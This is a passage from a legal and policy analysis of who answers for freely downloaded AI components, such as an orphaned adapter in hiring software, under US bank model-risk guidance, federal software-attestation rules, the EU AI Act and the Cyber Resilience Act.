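In June 2023 the three main US federal bank regulators (the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation) issued joint guidance on third-party relationships, from planning and due diligence through contract negotiation, monitoring and termination. It applies more widely than DORA's contract rules because it covers any business arrangement "by contract or otherwise", and under it a relationship may exist without a contract or payment. But an arrangement needs two parties, and it is hard to argue that a publisher who has never heard of the bank has entered into one.

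The 2023 guidance is more useful when information is missing. If a third party cannot or will not answer questions, the bank should document the limits of its due diligence, understand the resulting risks, and consider how to address them. It might look for other information, add controls or choose a different third party. A bank could apply the same steps to the adapter, and might well choose a different adapter.

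The regulators have separate guidance on models. The main text from 2011 was a Federal Reserve letter known as SR 11-7, until the three regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also called SR 26-2. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), they also withdrew a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering, a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and a handbook for bank examiners.

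SR 26-2 has a section on "vendor and other third-party products", which include data, parameter values (such as model weights) and complete models. The section doesn't say that the bank must have paid for them. It recognises that a bank may not receive a product's code, data or methodology, but says that the principles of model risk management still apply. The bank should have its own staff or an outside party validate the product, and should then monitor its results. It should also understand the product's design and development data. Where examining the theory behind a model is impractical, the guidance accepts alternatives such as comparing it with other models. However, the guidance does not explain how a bank could understand development data that nobody will describe.

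The old text, SR 11-7, was more specific about suppliers. Under it, banks were to require evidence from the vendor of how it had developed and tested the model, and to have a contingency plan in case the vendor stopped supporting the model or the model became unavailable. The new section on vendors doesn't call for a contingency plan, although a bank with an orphaned adapter needs one.

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving". This probably excludes the bank's downloaded language model, though the text does not define generative AI, and a model that only returns a score is arguably not generative. The guidance would cover a conventional fraud-detection model from the same website. For excluded tools, the bank has to determine the controls through its own risk management. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that the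 regulators plan to ask for information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

SR 26-2 is mild even for the models it covers. It is aimed mostly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it says that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisors can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. The guidance also defines model risk by its adverse financial consequences, so an unfairly rejected loan applicant would have to rely on fair-lending law instead.

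### The federal software attestation and its replacement

After the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which intruders hid malicious code in an update to widely used network software, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set rules for the software that federal agencies use. Its memorandum M-22-18, issued in September 2022, required agencies to obtain a self-attestation from the producer before using certain third-party software. This was a signed statement that the producer followed secure development practices. A second memorandum, M-23-16, adjusted the scope and deadlines in June 2023. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* describes the standard attestation form as an attempt to evaluate the government's software supply chain uniformly.

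Freely obtained software was a difficulty because a volunteer has no reason to sign a government form. M-22-18 allowed an approved outside assessor to vouch for open-source software in place of its producer. The final form, which the government's cybersecurity agency published in 2024, exempted open-source software that an agency obtained freely and directly. It also exempted the makers of components inside a larger product, and the seller of the finished product signed instead. A knowingly false statement on the form could be a crime.

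A company that sold CV-screening software containing an adapter from a deleted account could probably have signed the form honestly. The form required a good-faith effort to maintain a trusted supply chain for source code, and provenance records on third-party components "to the greatest extent feasible". The company could have scanned the adapter for malicious code and started its provenance record on the day of the download. It is doubtful that weights counted as software, since M-22-18 mentioned operating systems, applications and firmware but not models. By signing, the company also did not promise that the product worked well or treated applicants fairly.

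OMB withdrew both memoranda on 23 January 2026 and replaced them with M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026). The new memorandum calls the old processes "unproven and burdensome" and argues that they put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies may still ask for the form, or for a contract term requiring the producer to supply a list of the software's components, but they no longer have to. Each agency must keep a complete inventory of its software and hardware and write its own policies for checking them. According to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026), the development framework behind the form was mandatory and is now one of several references agencies can use.

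OMB has a point, because a producer's signed description of its own methods is weak evidence that its software is secure. But the form gave every agency a named person who had vouched for the product, and agencies now get one only if they ask. The change matters less for free downloads. M-26-05 makes each agency head ultimately responsible for the security of any software the agency allows on its network, with no exception for software that came free, but it sets no minimum for what the agency must check.

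### Three responses to the same adapter

These regimes deal with a component that has no supplier in three ways, and some of them use more than one.

| Response | Where it applies | Risks left uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the component out of scope | DORA's contract rules, on the better reading; the federal form, for software an agency downloaded itself | No promise from anyone, and no contract register that shows how many users share the component |
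| Have the user validate it | DORA's rules on the bank's own assets; SR 26-2, for non-generative models; M-26-05, in general terms | Faults that tests miss, and unfairness where the rules cover only security or financial loss |
| Make the seller of the finished product answer for it | DORA's contract terms, when a bank rents a system; the federal form, until January 2026 | A seller who knows no more than the buyer or cannot pay, and systems that users build for themselves |

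Leaving free components out of the contract rules could encourage banks to use them. A bank that rents a language model online must negotiate the Article 30 terms, keep a register entry and, for critical functions, plan its exit. It can avoid all of that by downloading similar weights from a stranger. It must then run, test and repair the model itself, which weakens the incentive, but a bank that considers only the paperwork could easily choose a component with no accountable supplier.

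Of the three, only validation by the user produces evidence about the adapter itself. But it wastes effort when a hundred banks each test the same file and none has to share the results, and a small bank may lack the staff to do it well. Making the seller responsible puts the work in one place and gives the buyer someone to claim against. This is probably the most useful arrangement for the hiring firm's customers, provided the firm has tested the adapter and can pay if it fails.

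None of the three requires anyone to warn users about a fault in the adapter, even if a researcher discovers that it responds to a hidden trigger phrase.

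## The EU AI Act: a written agreement that may be impossible to obtain

Under DORA, a bank must obtain certain promises from its technology providers, but a provider that dislikes the terms can refuse the business. For AI systems in sensitive areas, the EU AI Act requires both the supplier and the customer to make a written agreement. This helps an integrator if its supplier is reluctant, but not if the supplier has vanished.

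The Act has been in force since August 2024. It puts most of the duties for high-risk AI systems on the provider. The provider is the party that develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. High-risk systems include safety parts of certain regulated products and systems used for the purposes in Annex III, such as filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. The hiring firm is therefore the provider of a high-risk system, even though others made most of its parts.

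### Who has to agree, and on what

Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies something used in it. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The supplier's help must reflect the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Under recital 88, suppliers do not have to compromise their trade secrets, so a provider could have a signed agreement and still learn little about the training data. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, may publish voluntary model contract terms for these agreements.

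Under the same paragraph, third parties who offer tools, services, processes or components to the public under a free and open-source licence do not need to make the agreement. This exemption does not cover general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many systems.

Lawmakers changed this paragraph in July 2026 through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The original covered third parties that supply "an AI system, tools, services, components, or processes". The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 25*, adds "AI model" after "AI system" but leaves the exemption unchanged.

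The addition makes little difference to the duty. The exemption had always excluded general-purpose models from the "components" it covers, which makes sense only if models are components. Schnurr, writing just before the change became law, also counted models as components. But the new wording may have made the exemption less clear, because the duty now lists models and components separately while the exemption mentions only components. Someone could therefore argue that a small, single-purpose open model no longer qualifies. That is probably wrong, because the words "other than general-purpose AI models" would then have no purpose, and Recital 103 describes open-source AI components as including both models and data. The drafters could have avoided the question by adding the same two words to the exemption.

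### A duty that starts in December 2027

The hiring firm does not need any of these agreements yet, because the Omnibus delayed the block of high-risk rules that includes Article 25. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with an Annex III purpose, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because of product safety law. The original date for Annex III systems was 2 August 2026, but the technical standards and many national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect.

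The Act also has a grace period for systems already on the market. If the firm lawfully sells its software before 2 December 2027, it can go on selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, unless the design changes significantly. The firm therefore has a reason to keep the orphaned adapter, since replacing it with a properly documented one after that date might count as a significant change. It would do better to finish the replacement before then.

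General-purpose models have a separate timetable. Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### The exemption frees only the publisher

If the adapter's maker released it under an open licence, the maker owes the firm nothing under Article 25(4), and the firm has no agreement to seek. Under Article 16, the firm must still ensure that its system meets the requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its technical documentation must describe any pre-trained systems or tools it took from third parties and how it used or modified them. The Omnibus allows smaller companies to use a simplified form for this documentation, but they still need the information to complete it.

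The firm loses the information that Schnurr suggests suppliers could provide. For risk management, they could describe the component's intended purpose, the risks they found and the tests they ran. For accuracy and robustness, they could explain when performance drops and which vulnerabilities they know of. After the sale, they could send updates and report serious incidents, including those in other systems that use the same component.

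The firm can do some of this work itself. Schnurr accepts that a provider can in principle test the performance of its finished system independently. The firm also runs the weights on its own machines, so it can keep complete logs, whereas a customer renting a model over the internet often cannot. But it has no substitute for incident reports from other users.

The main argument for exempting publishers is that they do not know who uses their work. An adapter may have thousands of users, and a volunteer who had to make a written agreement with each one that builds a high-risk system would probably stop publishing. *Recital 89*, in the Act's preamble, states that publishers of open components should not have to meet these duties towards the firms that use their work. It would instead encourage them to provide model cards and data sheets, which are standard descriptions of a model or dataset.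 Lawmakers also wanted to protect the research and innovation that come from open releases. A duty on a pseudonymous account would also be almost impossible to enforce.

The objection is that an open licence gives the firm permission to use a component but not the information it needs for compliance. The exemption covers the person who may be the only one who knows how the adapter was made, and the firm remains responsible without being able to find out. Encouragement has achieved little so far, given that few developers on Hugging Face declare their training data. The exemption also treats a large company that releases a single-purpose model the same as a hobbyist. Lawmakers were probably right to exempt hobbyists, since forcing volunteers to sign agreements would produce little information and lead them to publish fewer adapters. But they could have asked businesses to provide a basic description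 of the open components they publish.

### Other relief for open releases

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act, unless someone places them on the market or puts them into service as high-risk systems, or they fall under the Act's prohibitions or transparency rules. The exemption applies to systems, not models, so it does not cover the publisher of the firm's base model. It does not cover the firm either, because the firm supplies a high-risk system.

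Article 2(12) does matter to a company that turns somebody else's open-source chatbot into a hiring tool. By changing the chatbot's purpose, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25(1). Article 25(2) normally requires the original provider to cooperate, and the Omnibus specified that this includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But if the chatbot was outside the Act when its maker released it, the maker probably does not owe this help. Any original provider can also avoid the Article 25(2) duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, an opt-out that Article 25(4) does not offer.

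Providers of general-purpose models normally have to keep technical documentation for the authorities and supply documentation to companies that build the model into their systems. Article 53(2) removes both duties if the licence allows anyone to access, use, modify and distribute the model, and if the weights and information on the model's architecture and use are public. Under the same conditions, Article 54(6) exempts providers outside the EU from appointing a representative there. Neither exemption applies to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Exempt providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content.

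The publisher of the firm's base model therefore does not have to give integrators the standard documentation, and if it is based outside the EU, it needs no representative there for the firm to write to. But because its model is general-purpose, it still has to make a written agreement under Article 25(4) with the provider of any high-risk system to which it supplies the model. The difference is odd but defensible, because a high-risk provider needs more than general documentation. In practice, though, writing one set of documents for everyone would be much less work for the publisher than dealing with each provider separately.

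The firm does get some information about its base model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what a publisher must make public to qualify for these exemptions, including the model's capabilities and limitations, its types of input and output, and the technical means for building it into a system. The firm can also complain to the AI Office if the publisher breaks the Act's rules, and the Commission can fine the publisher up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The firm has nothing this close to an accountable counterparty for any other component. But it would receive none of the fine, and a complaint might not get its questions answered.

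### Components with no exemption and no agreement

Whether a component is exempt from Article 25(4) depends largely on its licence. The Commission's guidelines describe which licences count as free and open-source under Articles 53(2) and 54(6). The term presumably has the same meaning in Article 25(4), but the guidelines do not bind the national authorities that will supervise most high-risk systems.

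According to the guidelines, a licence fails the test if it limits users to research or non-commercial work, forbids redistribution, or requires a separate licence above a certain number of users. The publisher also must not charge for the model indirectly, such as by making users buy support or by offering the model only on its own website alongside paid advertisements. Optional paid support is acceptable. A licence may include safety restrictions if they are proportionate and based on objective criteria, so some Responsible AI Licences might pass.

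| Component | Does the exemption from Article 25(4) apply? | Can the firm get an agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter or single-purpose model under Apache 2.0 or MIT | Yes, on the better reading | It does not need one |
| General-purpose model under Apache 2.0 or MIT | No | Only if the publisher is willing |
| Custom licence with a limit on user numbers | Probably not | Perhaps, if the publisher sells commercial terms |
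| Responsible AI Licence | Depends on the restrictions | Unlikely if an individual published it |
| Non-commercial licence | No | Only along with a commercial licence, which the firm needs anyway |
| No licence | No | Not if the publisher has gone |
| Leaked weights | No | Almost certainly not |

The table lists general-purpose models separately because the exemption does not cover them, whatever their licence. Perversely, the hiring firm therefore needs a written agreement for its base model, which a well-known company published with documentation, but perhaps not for an adapter made by someone nobody can identify.

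The adapter is exempt only if it came with an open licence, and an authority might not accept a bare "MIT" label on its download page as proof. The maker can no longer correct the page. If there was no licence, Article 25(4) requires an agreement with someone the firm has already tried and failed to reach. The dataset has the same problem, because recital 88 covers components that a provider uses to train or test its system.

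The firm has no permission to use non-commercial or leaked components in a product, so the missing agreement is the lesser problem for those. The harder cases are components that the firm may lawfully use but whose publishers won't sign an agreement. These include many open general-purpose models.

Because the firm could use a different component or train its own, its argument that the law cannot require the impossible would be weak. On a strict reading, the Act keeps a component out of high-risk systems if its supplier won't sign and no exemption applies. But that would exclude most free general-purpose models from hiring, education and credit scoring, and it is hard to believe that lawmakers intended this without saying so.

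A publisher could solve much of the problem by offering a standard agreement that any provider of a high-risk system can accept online, with the model's documentation attached. Article 25(4) requires the agreement to be written but not individually negotiated, and the AI Office could draft suitable terms. This would work for a company that publishes a popular base model, but not for an orphaned adapter.

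The consequences for a firm that went ahead without an agreement are also unclear. Article 99(4), as adopted in 2024, sets fines for providers who breach their duties under Article 16 but does not mention Article 25(4). Member states can set other penalties. In practice, an authority might be more concerned about gaps in the firm's technical documentation than about the missing agreement.

### Would tying the duty to contracts help?

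In a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, Schnurr proposes a narrower reading of Article 25(4). The duty would apply only to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. Each of those suppliers would get the necessary information from its own suppliers, contract by contract along the chain. A supplier could also rule out high-risk uses in its terms, unless it knew about such a use and had accepted it.

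He worries mainly that duties meant for high-risk systems could otherwise spread through the whole digital economy. An AI agent might call an online search service while it is running, and the service's operator would not know that the service had become part of a hiring system. The proposal would also suit large technology companies, which supply components to many customers. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared, although the views are Schnurr's own.

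Schnurr's reading works well if each company in the chain has a contract with the next. If the hiring firm rented its base model from a cloud company, it could ask that company for information, and the cloud company could ask the model's maker. But the firm downloaded its components, so it has no contract with a supplier. Under his reading, the firm would no longer be breaking Article 25(4), but it would know no more about the adapter than before.

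The proposal also fits poorly with the Act's text. Lawmakers deliberately excluded general-purpose models from the open-source exemption, presumably because they wanted some publishers of open models to make these agreements. These publishers rarely have a contract with the people who download their work. If the duty depended on a contract, the exclusion would matter only in unusual cases, such as when a publisher also sells support to the firm. The proposal would also give publishers a reason to refuse contracts, because signing one would bring the duty into effect.

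Still, the proposal has some merit, because authorities should not spend time asking for a document that nobody can obtain, and they could look at the firm's tests instead. Schnurr also admits that cooperation under a contract may break down after a serious incident, when the provider needs it most, and he suggests that regulators may have to create fallback mechanisms. One of his ideas is a shared database of AI incidents, similar to those in aviation and cybersecurity. This would probably help the hiring firm more than his reading of Article 25(4), because other users could report a fault in the adapter without having a contract with anyone.

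### When the firm becomes the provider of the model itself

So far the hiring firm has been the provider of a system, and somebody else has been the provider of the general-purpose model inside it. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 describe how the firm could become the provider of both. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission's download page showed no revised version in May 2026.

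Whoever develops a general-purpose model and uploads it to a public repository is normally its provider, and the host is not. If the developer first makes the model available outside the EU and an integrator then builds it into a system for the EU market, the developer is still the provider unless it has clearly and unequivocally excluded the model's distribution and use in the EU, including its use in systems meant for the EU. If it has, the integrator becomes the model's provider. One such exclusion is in Tencent's licence for several of its Hunyuan models, which does not apply in the EU.

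An integrator in this position would have to document the training of a model it did not train, adopt a copyright policy for it and summarise training data it has never seen. The open-source exemptions probably wouldn't help, because a licence that excludes a whole region does not allow everyone to use the model. The integrator would also be using the model without permission. The hiring firm should check every licence for territorial limits before it downloads anything.

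A firm can also become a model's provider by modifying it in a way that significantly changes its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a practical guide, the Commission treats the firm as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. The firm's duties then cover only the modification. For example, it must document the changes and the new training data.

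The guidelines give a formula for estimating the number of operations needed to train a typical large language model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. For each weight and each token, training takes about two operations to calculate the model's output and four to work out how to adjust the weights.

Suppose the publisher trained the firm's base model, which has 8 billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens:

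6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 operations

This is more than 10^23 operations, the level above which the Commission generally treats a model that produces text as general-purpose. It is far below the 10^25 that would suggest systemic risk. The firm would become a provider only if it used more than one third of the total, which is 2.4 × 10^23 operations.

The firm tunes the system on 10 million tokens, equal to about 10,000 CVs and job descriptions if each pair takes up 1,000 tokens:

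6 × (8 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^6) = 4.8 × 10^17 operations

The threshold is 500,000 times higher. The true figure would be lower if the firm trained only an adapter, because it would not have to calculate updates for the frozen weights. Going through the data five times would bring the total to at most 2.4 × 10^18, a hundred-thousandth of the threshold. To reach the threshold, the firm would need to train the whole model on about 5 trillion tokens.

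If a modifier doesn't know how much computing power went into the original model and cannot estimate it, the guidelines provide a fallback threshold. This is one third of 10^23 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^22, for a model without systemic risk, and one third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk. The hiring firm would be about 70,000 times below the lower figure, so it would stay under the threshold either way. But in this example the fallback is about a seventh of the normal threshold, so a company planning very large modifications has a reason to prefer a base model whose publisher discloses how much computing power was used to train it.

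The European Commission expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances. This is sensible for rules about general-purpose models, since otherwise thousands of hobbyists would have to document small changes. But the computing power used to train an adapter is a poor guide to its effect in a particular job. The hiring firm's adapter probably took less than a millionth of the computing power used to train the base model, yet it largely determines how the system ranks applicants.

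The adapter's maker almost certainly stayed below the threshold too, so it never had to document the modification as a model provider. The base model's publisher has no duty to document someone else's change. Only the hiring firm has to explain the adapter to the authorities, as the provider of the finished system.

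## The EU Cyber Resilience Act: duties for those who use open-source software

A single sentence in the AI Act exempts the publishers of many open components, leaving the provider of the finished system to comply without their help. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), the EU's security law for software and connected devices, covers open-source software in much more detail. It defines several roles for the people around an open-source project, most with light duties or none, and sets out what a company must do when it builds their work into a product.

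The CRA, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers software and hardware that can connect to a device or network and are supplied in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. The manufacturer, meaning whoever markets the product under their own name, must assess its security risks, design the product to address them, fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period and declare that the product complies.

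Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report attacks since 11 September 2026. When a manufacturer learns that someone is exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it has 24 hours to alert a national incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A fuller report is due within 72 hours, and a final one within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Reports of severe security incidents follow a similar timetable. The manufacturer must also warn affected users. According to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the reporting duties also cover products that were on the market before December 2027.

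Whether the CRA covers the hiring firm depends on how employers get its software. If they install it on their own computers, the software is a product and the firm is its manufacturer. If they only use it over the internet, it is normally a service outside the CRA, as Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains. If the firm supplies an app that cannot score a CV without a program on the firm's servers, that program counts as part of the product. The rest of this section assumes that employers install the software.

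### Who answers for free software

The European Commission published guidance on the CRA on 27 July 2026, as C(2026) 5252, after consulting on a draft in March. The guidance is not binding, but Jones Day expects the authorities to use it to interpret the rules consistently.

The CRA defines free and open-source software as software whose source code is "openly shared" and whose licence allows anyone to access, use, modify and redistribute it. Orrick reports that the final guidance takes "openly shared" to mean available to the public, so code that only paying customers can see does not qualify, whatever its licence.

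Open-source software is the responsibility of whoever publishes it and has primary control over its development, releases and distribution. A programmer who submits improvements but does not control the releases is a contributor and has no duties under the Act. The European Commission's draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) adds that technical permission to change the code does not by itself make someone responsible for it.

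A person or company that controls the software becomes its manufacturer by making money from it. This includes charging for the software, or giving it away and selling something through it, as in the draft's example of a free VPN app whose users can pay for extra servers. Requiring users to hand over personal data for advertising also counts. Selling help separately does not count, and the draft gives the example of a free command-line tool whose author offers optional training and consultancy, which is close to what Stenberg's team does with curl. A donation link does not make someone a manufacturer either, unless the donations work as a price, for instance because only donors receive security updates.

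If nobody monetises the software, an individual who publishes it has no duties under the CRA, but a company or foundation may be an open-source software steward. A steward is a legal person that systematically supports particular open-source software intended for commercial use and ensures that it remains viable. Orrick notes that a company offering a paid and a free version can be the manufacturer of one and the steward of the other. The rules are looser for non-profits. In another of the draft's examples, an organisation earns money from search engines through its free browser, but the browser does not count as being on the market because the organisation spends everything left after costs on non-profit aims.

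A package repository, a site from which programmers download ready-made software, has a distributor's duties only if it supplies software commercially. Merely hosting software does not count as supplying it. Hosting is also a form of support that can make an organisation a steward, but only for specific software that it sustains.

| Role | Test | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Monetises software it controls, or markets a product that contains other people's software | All of the manufacturer's duties, for its own product |
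| Steward | A legal person that sustains free software for commercial use without placing it on the market | A security policy, cooperation with authorities and some reporting |
| Individual maintainer | A natural person who controls the releases and does not monetise them | None |
| Contributor | Provides code but does not control the releases | None |
| Package repository | Hosts software without supplying it commercially | None |

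### A free library in a commercial product

Example 28 of the draft applies these tests to a case much like the hiring firm's. An individual publishes a free library on a public package repository, maintains it actively and adds a link for donations. A manufacturer downloads the library without paying and builds it into a product. The developer and the repository have no obligations under the CRA, but the manufacturer must exercise due diligence.

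According to Orrick, the final guidance supports the same result. Software that its publisher gives away is not on the market, an individual who offers a free version is outside the CRA, and a donation link does not show an intent to profit. A manufacturer that integrates the software must still exercise due diligence. The repository's position rests on recital 20 of the CRA, which guidance cannot change.

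Depierre would have little reason to object to this outcome, because the law does not treat the volunteer as a supplier and gives the work to the company that chose to use the code. The company earns money from the product, knows what it is for and has an address where authorities can reach it. But it may understand the library far less well than the author does, and hundreds of other companies may be checking the same code.

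### What the manufacturer owes

Article 13(5) requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence so that third-party components "do not compromise the cybersecurity of the product". It expressly includes free components that nobody has placed on the market. The checking required depends on the component and its risk. Recital 34 suggests looking for proof that the component complies with the CRA (such as a CE marking), reviewing its history of security updates, searching public vulnerability databases, or running further security tests. One of these may be enough.

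Most of these checks are easy for a library from an active project. The hiring firm's adapter, however, has no CE marking, and the account that published it no longer exists, so there are no updates to review. Vulnerability databases mainly record flaws in code, so they are unlikely to list problems with the adapter. The remaining option is for the firm to run its own security tests, which recital 34 allows.

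Under Article 13(6), a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to whoever makes or maintains the component, and must deal with it in its own product. If the manufacturer develops a fix, it must share the relevant code or documentation with the maintainer. If a company like MetLife, which demanded answers from Stenberg, sold a product containing curl and found a flaw in curl, it would have to report the flaw to him and share any fix it developed, but he would not have to reply.

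Reporting flaws to the maintainer is a sensible answer to hundreds of companies checking the same library, because one company's discovery can reach the rest through the maintainer. But if the hiring firm finds a flaw in its adapter, it has no maintainer to tell, so other users of the same file won't hear about it this way. The firm may voluntarily notify ENISA or a national response team under Article 15. ENISA can add a publicly known vulnerability to the European database once a fix exists and the manufacturer of the affected product agrees. That would help other users of the adapter only if the entry identified the adapter as well as the firm's software.

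The firm has to repair the flaw even if no one receives its report. Its duty to handle vulnerabilities covers the whole product, including every integrated component, for at least five years, or for as long as people are likely to use the product if that is shorter. In setting this support period, the firm may consider how long others will support the product's core components. It cannot go below the minimum because an adapter has been abandoned, so a firm that uses an abandoned component takes on several years of maintenance.

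The firm also has less freedom to accept risks than under ISO/IEC 42001, where the managing director could approve any remaining risk. Orrick reports that, under the final guidance, a manufacturer cannot use its own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs to decide what level of security is acceptable. If the available safeguards cannot deal with a risk adequately, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or purpose. This could mean removing an adapter that nobody can repair.

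A manufacturer that can no longer comply with the CRA because it is about to cease operations must tell the authorities beforehand and, as far as possible, its users. Individuals who give their work away have no such duty, so the adapter's maker could delete the account without telling anyone.

### What a steward owes

Article 24 requires a steward to have a documented cybersecurity policy. The policy must encourage secure development, effective handling and voluntary reporting of vulnerabilities, and the sharing of information about them within the open-source community. A steward must also cooperate with market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products, and show them the policy on request.

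A steward's reporting duties depend on its involvement in the project. Under the March draft, a steward that only manages a project's brand, organises events or collects donations does not have to report attacks, though it should tell the maintainers anything it learns. One that runs the project's servers must report severe incidents affecting them. If it also employs developers to work on the software, it must report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. Rico's announcement, *Update to the Stewards white paper*, shows that open-source organisations have already built these levels into their own advice to stewards.

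An integrator cannot treat a steward as an accountable supplier. The steward is identifiable and may give some notice of faults, but Article 24 does not oblige it to answer a manufacturer's questions, repair anything or pay for losses. Stewards face no administrative fines, according to the European Commission's page on open source, and under recital 120 member states should not impose other financial penalties on them. An authority could still demand a steward's cooperation. This leniency is deliberate, because foundations and companies might stop supporting free software if doing so exposed them to a manufacturer's liabilities.

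### A voluntary attestation

Integrators would have less checking to do if someone trustworthy had already assessed the open-source components they use. Article 25 empowers the Commission to create voluntary programmes that assess whether open-source software meets some or all of the CRA's security requirements. Under recital 21, an integrator, a user or a public authority could start or pay for an assessment in place of the developer, which makes these programmes especially suitable for software whose developer has lost interest or disappeared.

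Article 25 leaves it to the Commission to create an attestation programme by adopting further rules, and sets no deadline for doing so. The Commission's power to adopt them runs for five years from 10 December 2024 and then renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. Manufacturers preparing for December 2027 would be unwise to count on an attestation being available. An attestation would also only assess the software's security, without committing anyone to repair it later.

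The technical standards are late too. No standard that would give a manufacturer a legal presumption of compliance was available by 27 July 2026, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). In its timeline *EU AI Act and CRA*, the Open Source Initiative expects further standards on 30 October 2027, six weeks before the main duties begin.

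### Are weights software?

All of these roles concern software. The CRA defines software as the part of an electronic system made of "computer code", and a component as a piece of software or hardware. A downloaded program that runs a model clearly qualifies as software, but it is less clear that the model's weights do.

The narrow reading treats weights as data rather than software. A program reads them and multiplies them by other numbers, much as a photo viewer reads an image file, and the processor never executes them as instructions. The Commission's draft supports this reading. It describes computer code as either machine code, which a processor executes directly, or source code, which consists of instructions and statements in a programming language. Nobody wrote the 8 billion weights of the hiring firm's base model in a programming language. Lawmakers also distinguished between the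 two in Recital 17, which refers to "software and data" that people share openly.

The case for including weights is that they contain nearly everything that distinguishes one language model from another, while the program that runs them is fairly short and much the same for many models. Machine code is also a string of numbers, and it matters to security because a machine acts on it. The draft treats compiled and interpreted code alike, and one could describe weights as interpreted by the surrounding program. Recital 8 calls for technology-neutral requirements. If weights fall outside the law, a company could sell a bare model for detecting network attacks without any of a manufacturer's duties, while the seller of a conventional program for the same job would have all of them.

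The narrow reading is probably right, because the broad one would count as "code" anything that affects what a computer does, including most configuration files and many spreadsheets. But the example of the attack detector shows that the narrow reading leaves a gap. In a discussion reported by LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, a speaker named Stewart raised a related concern that the CRA does not cover the relationship between datasets and trained models. Another speaker, Rybczyńska, agreed and pointed out that models increasingly do security-critical work in products such as firewalls.

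Whether an adapter counts as software depends on whether the base model's weights do, since both consist of the same kind of numbers. The case for treating a dataset as software is much weaker, because its texts and tables do not run and the finished system need not contain them after training. However, a model's page may include a program for loading the weights, and some older file formats can run code when opened. The CRA's rules on software apply to that code whether or not the weights count as software.

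The Commission has not settled how the CRA applies to model weights. Its March draft does not mention weights in the passage on computer code, and leaves the relationship between the CRA and the AI Act to possible later guidance. Orrick reports that the final text does the same.

### Open source without source code

Even if a court treated weights as software, they would be open-source software only if their source code were openly shared, and it is hard to say what that source code would be. On a strict view, it is the training program and training data that produced the weights. Few popular open models would pass, since publishers such as Qwen release the weights but not the data. On a more generous view, the source is whatever people need to change the model. The draft says access to source code is necessary because nobody can practically modify software without it, yet people often modify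 open models using only the weights, as somebody did to make the hiring firm's adapter.

The lighter treatment of unmonetised software applies only to open-source software. Microchip's *Securing the Intangibles* notes that the July guidance distinguishes open-source software from software that is merely free of charge. For the latter, the ordinary definition of a manufacturer applies, and it covers companies that supply products in the course of business without charging for them. A company that regularly releases free models to attract customers could therefore have a manufacturer's full set of duties if those models do not count as open-source.

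| Status of weights | Company that gives them away | Individual who gives them away | Company that builds them into a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not software | No duties for the weights | No duties | Must secure the product as a whole |
| Open-source software | Possibly a steward | No duties | Also owes due diligence and reports to the maintainer |
| Software, but not open source | Possibly a manufacturer | Probably no duties | The same, and may find a CE marking to check |

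The middle columns separate companies from individuals, but the publisher of the hiring firm's adapter used a pseudonym, so nobody can tell whether it was a company or an individual.

### When weights ship inside a product

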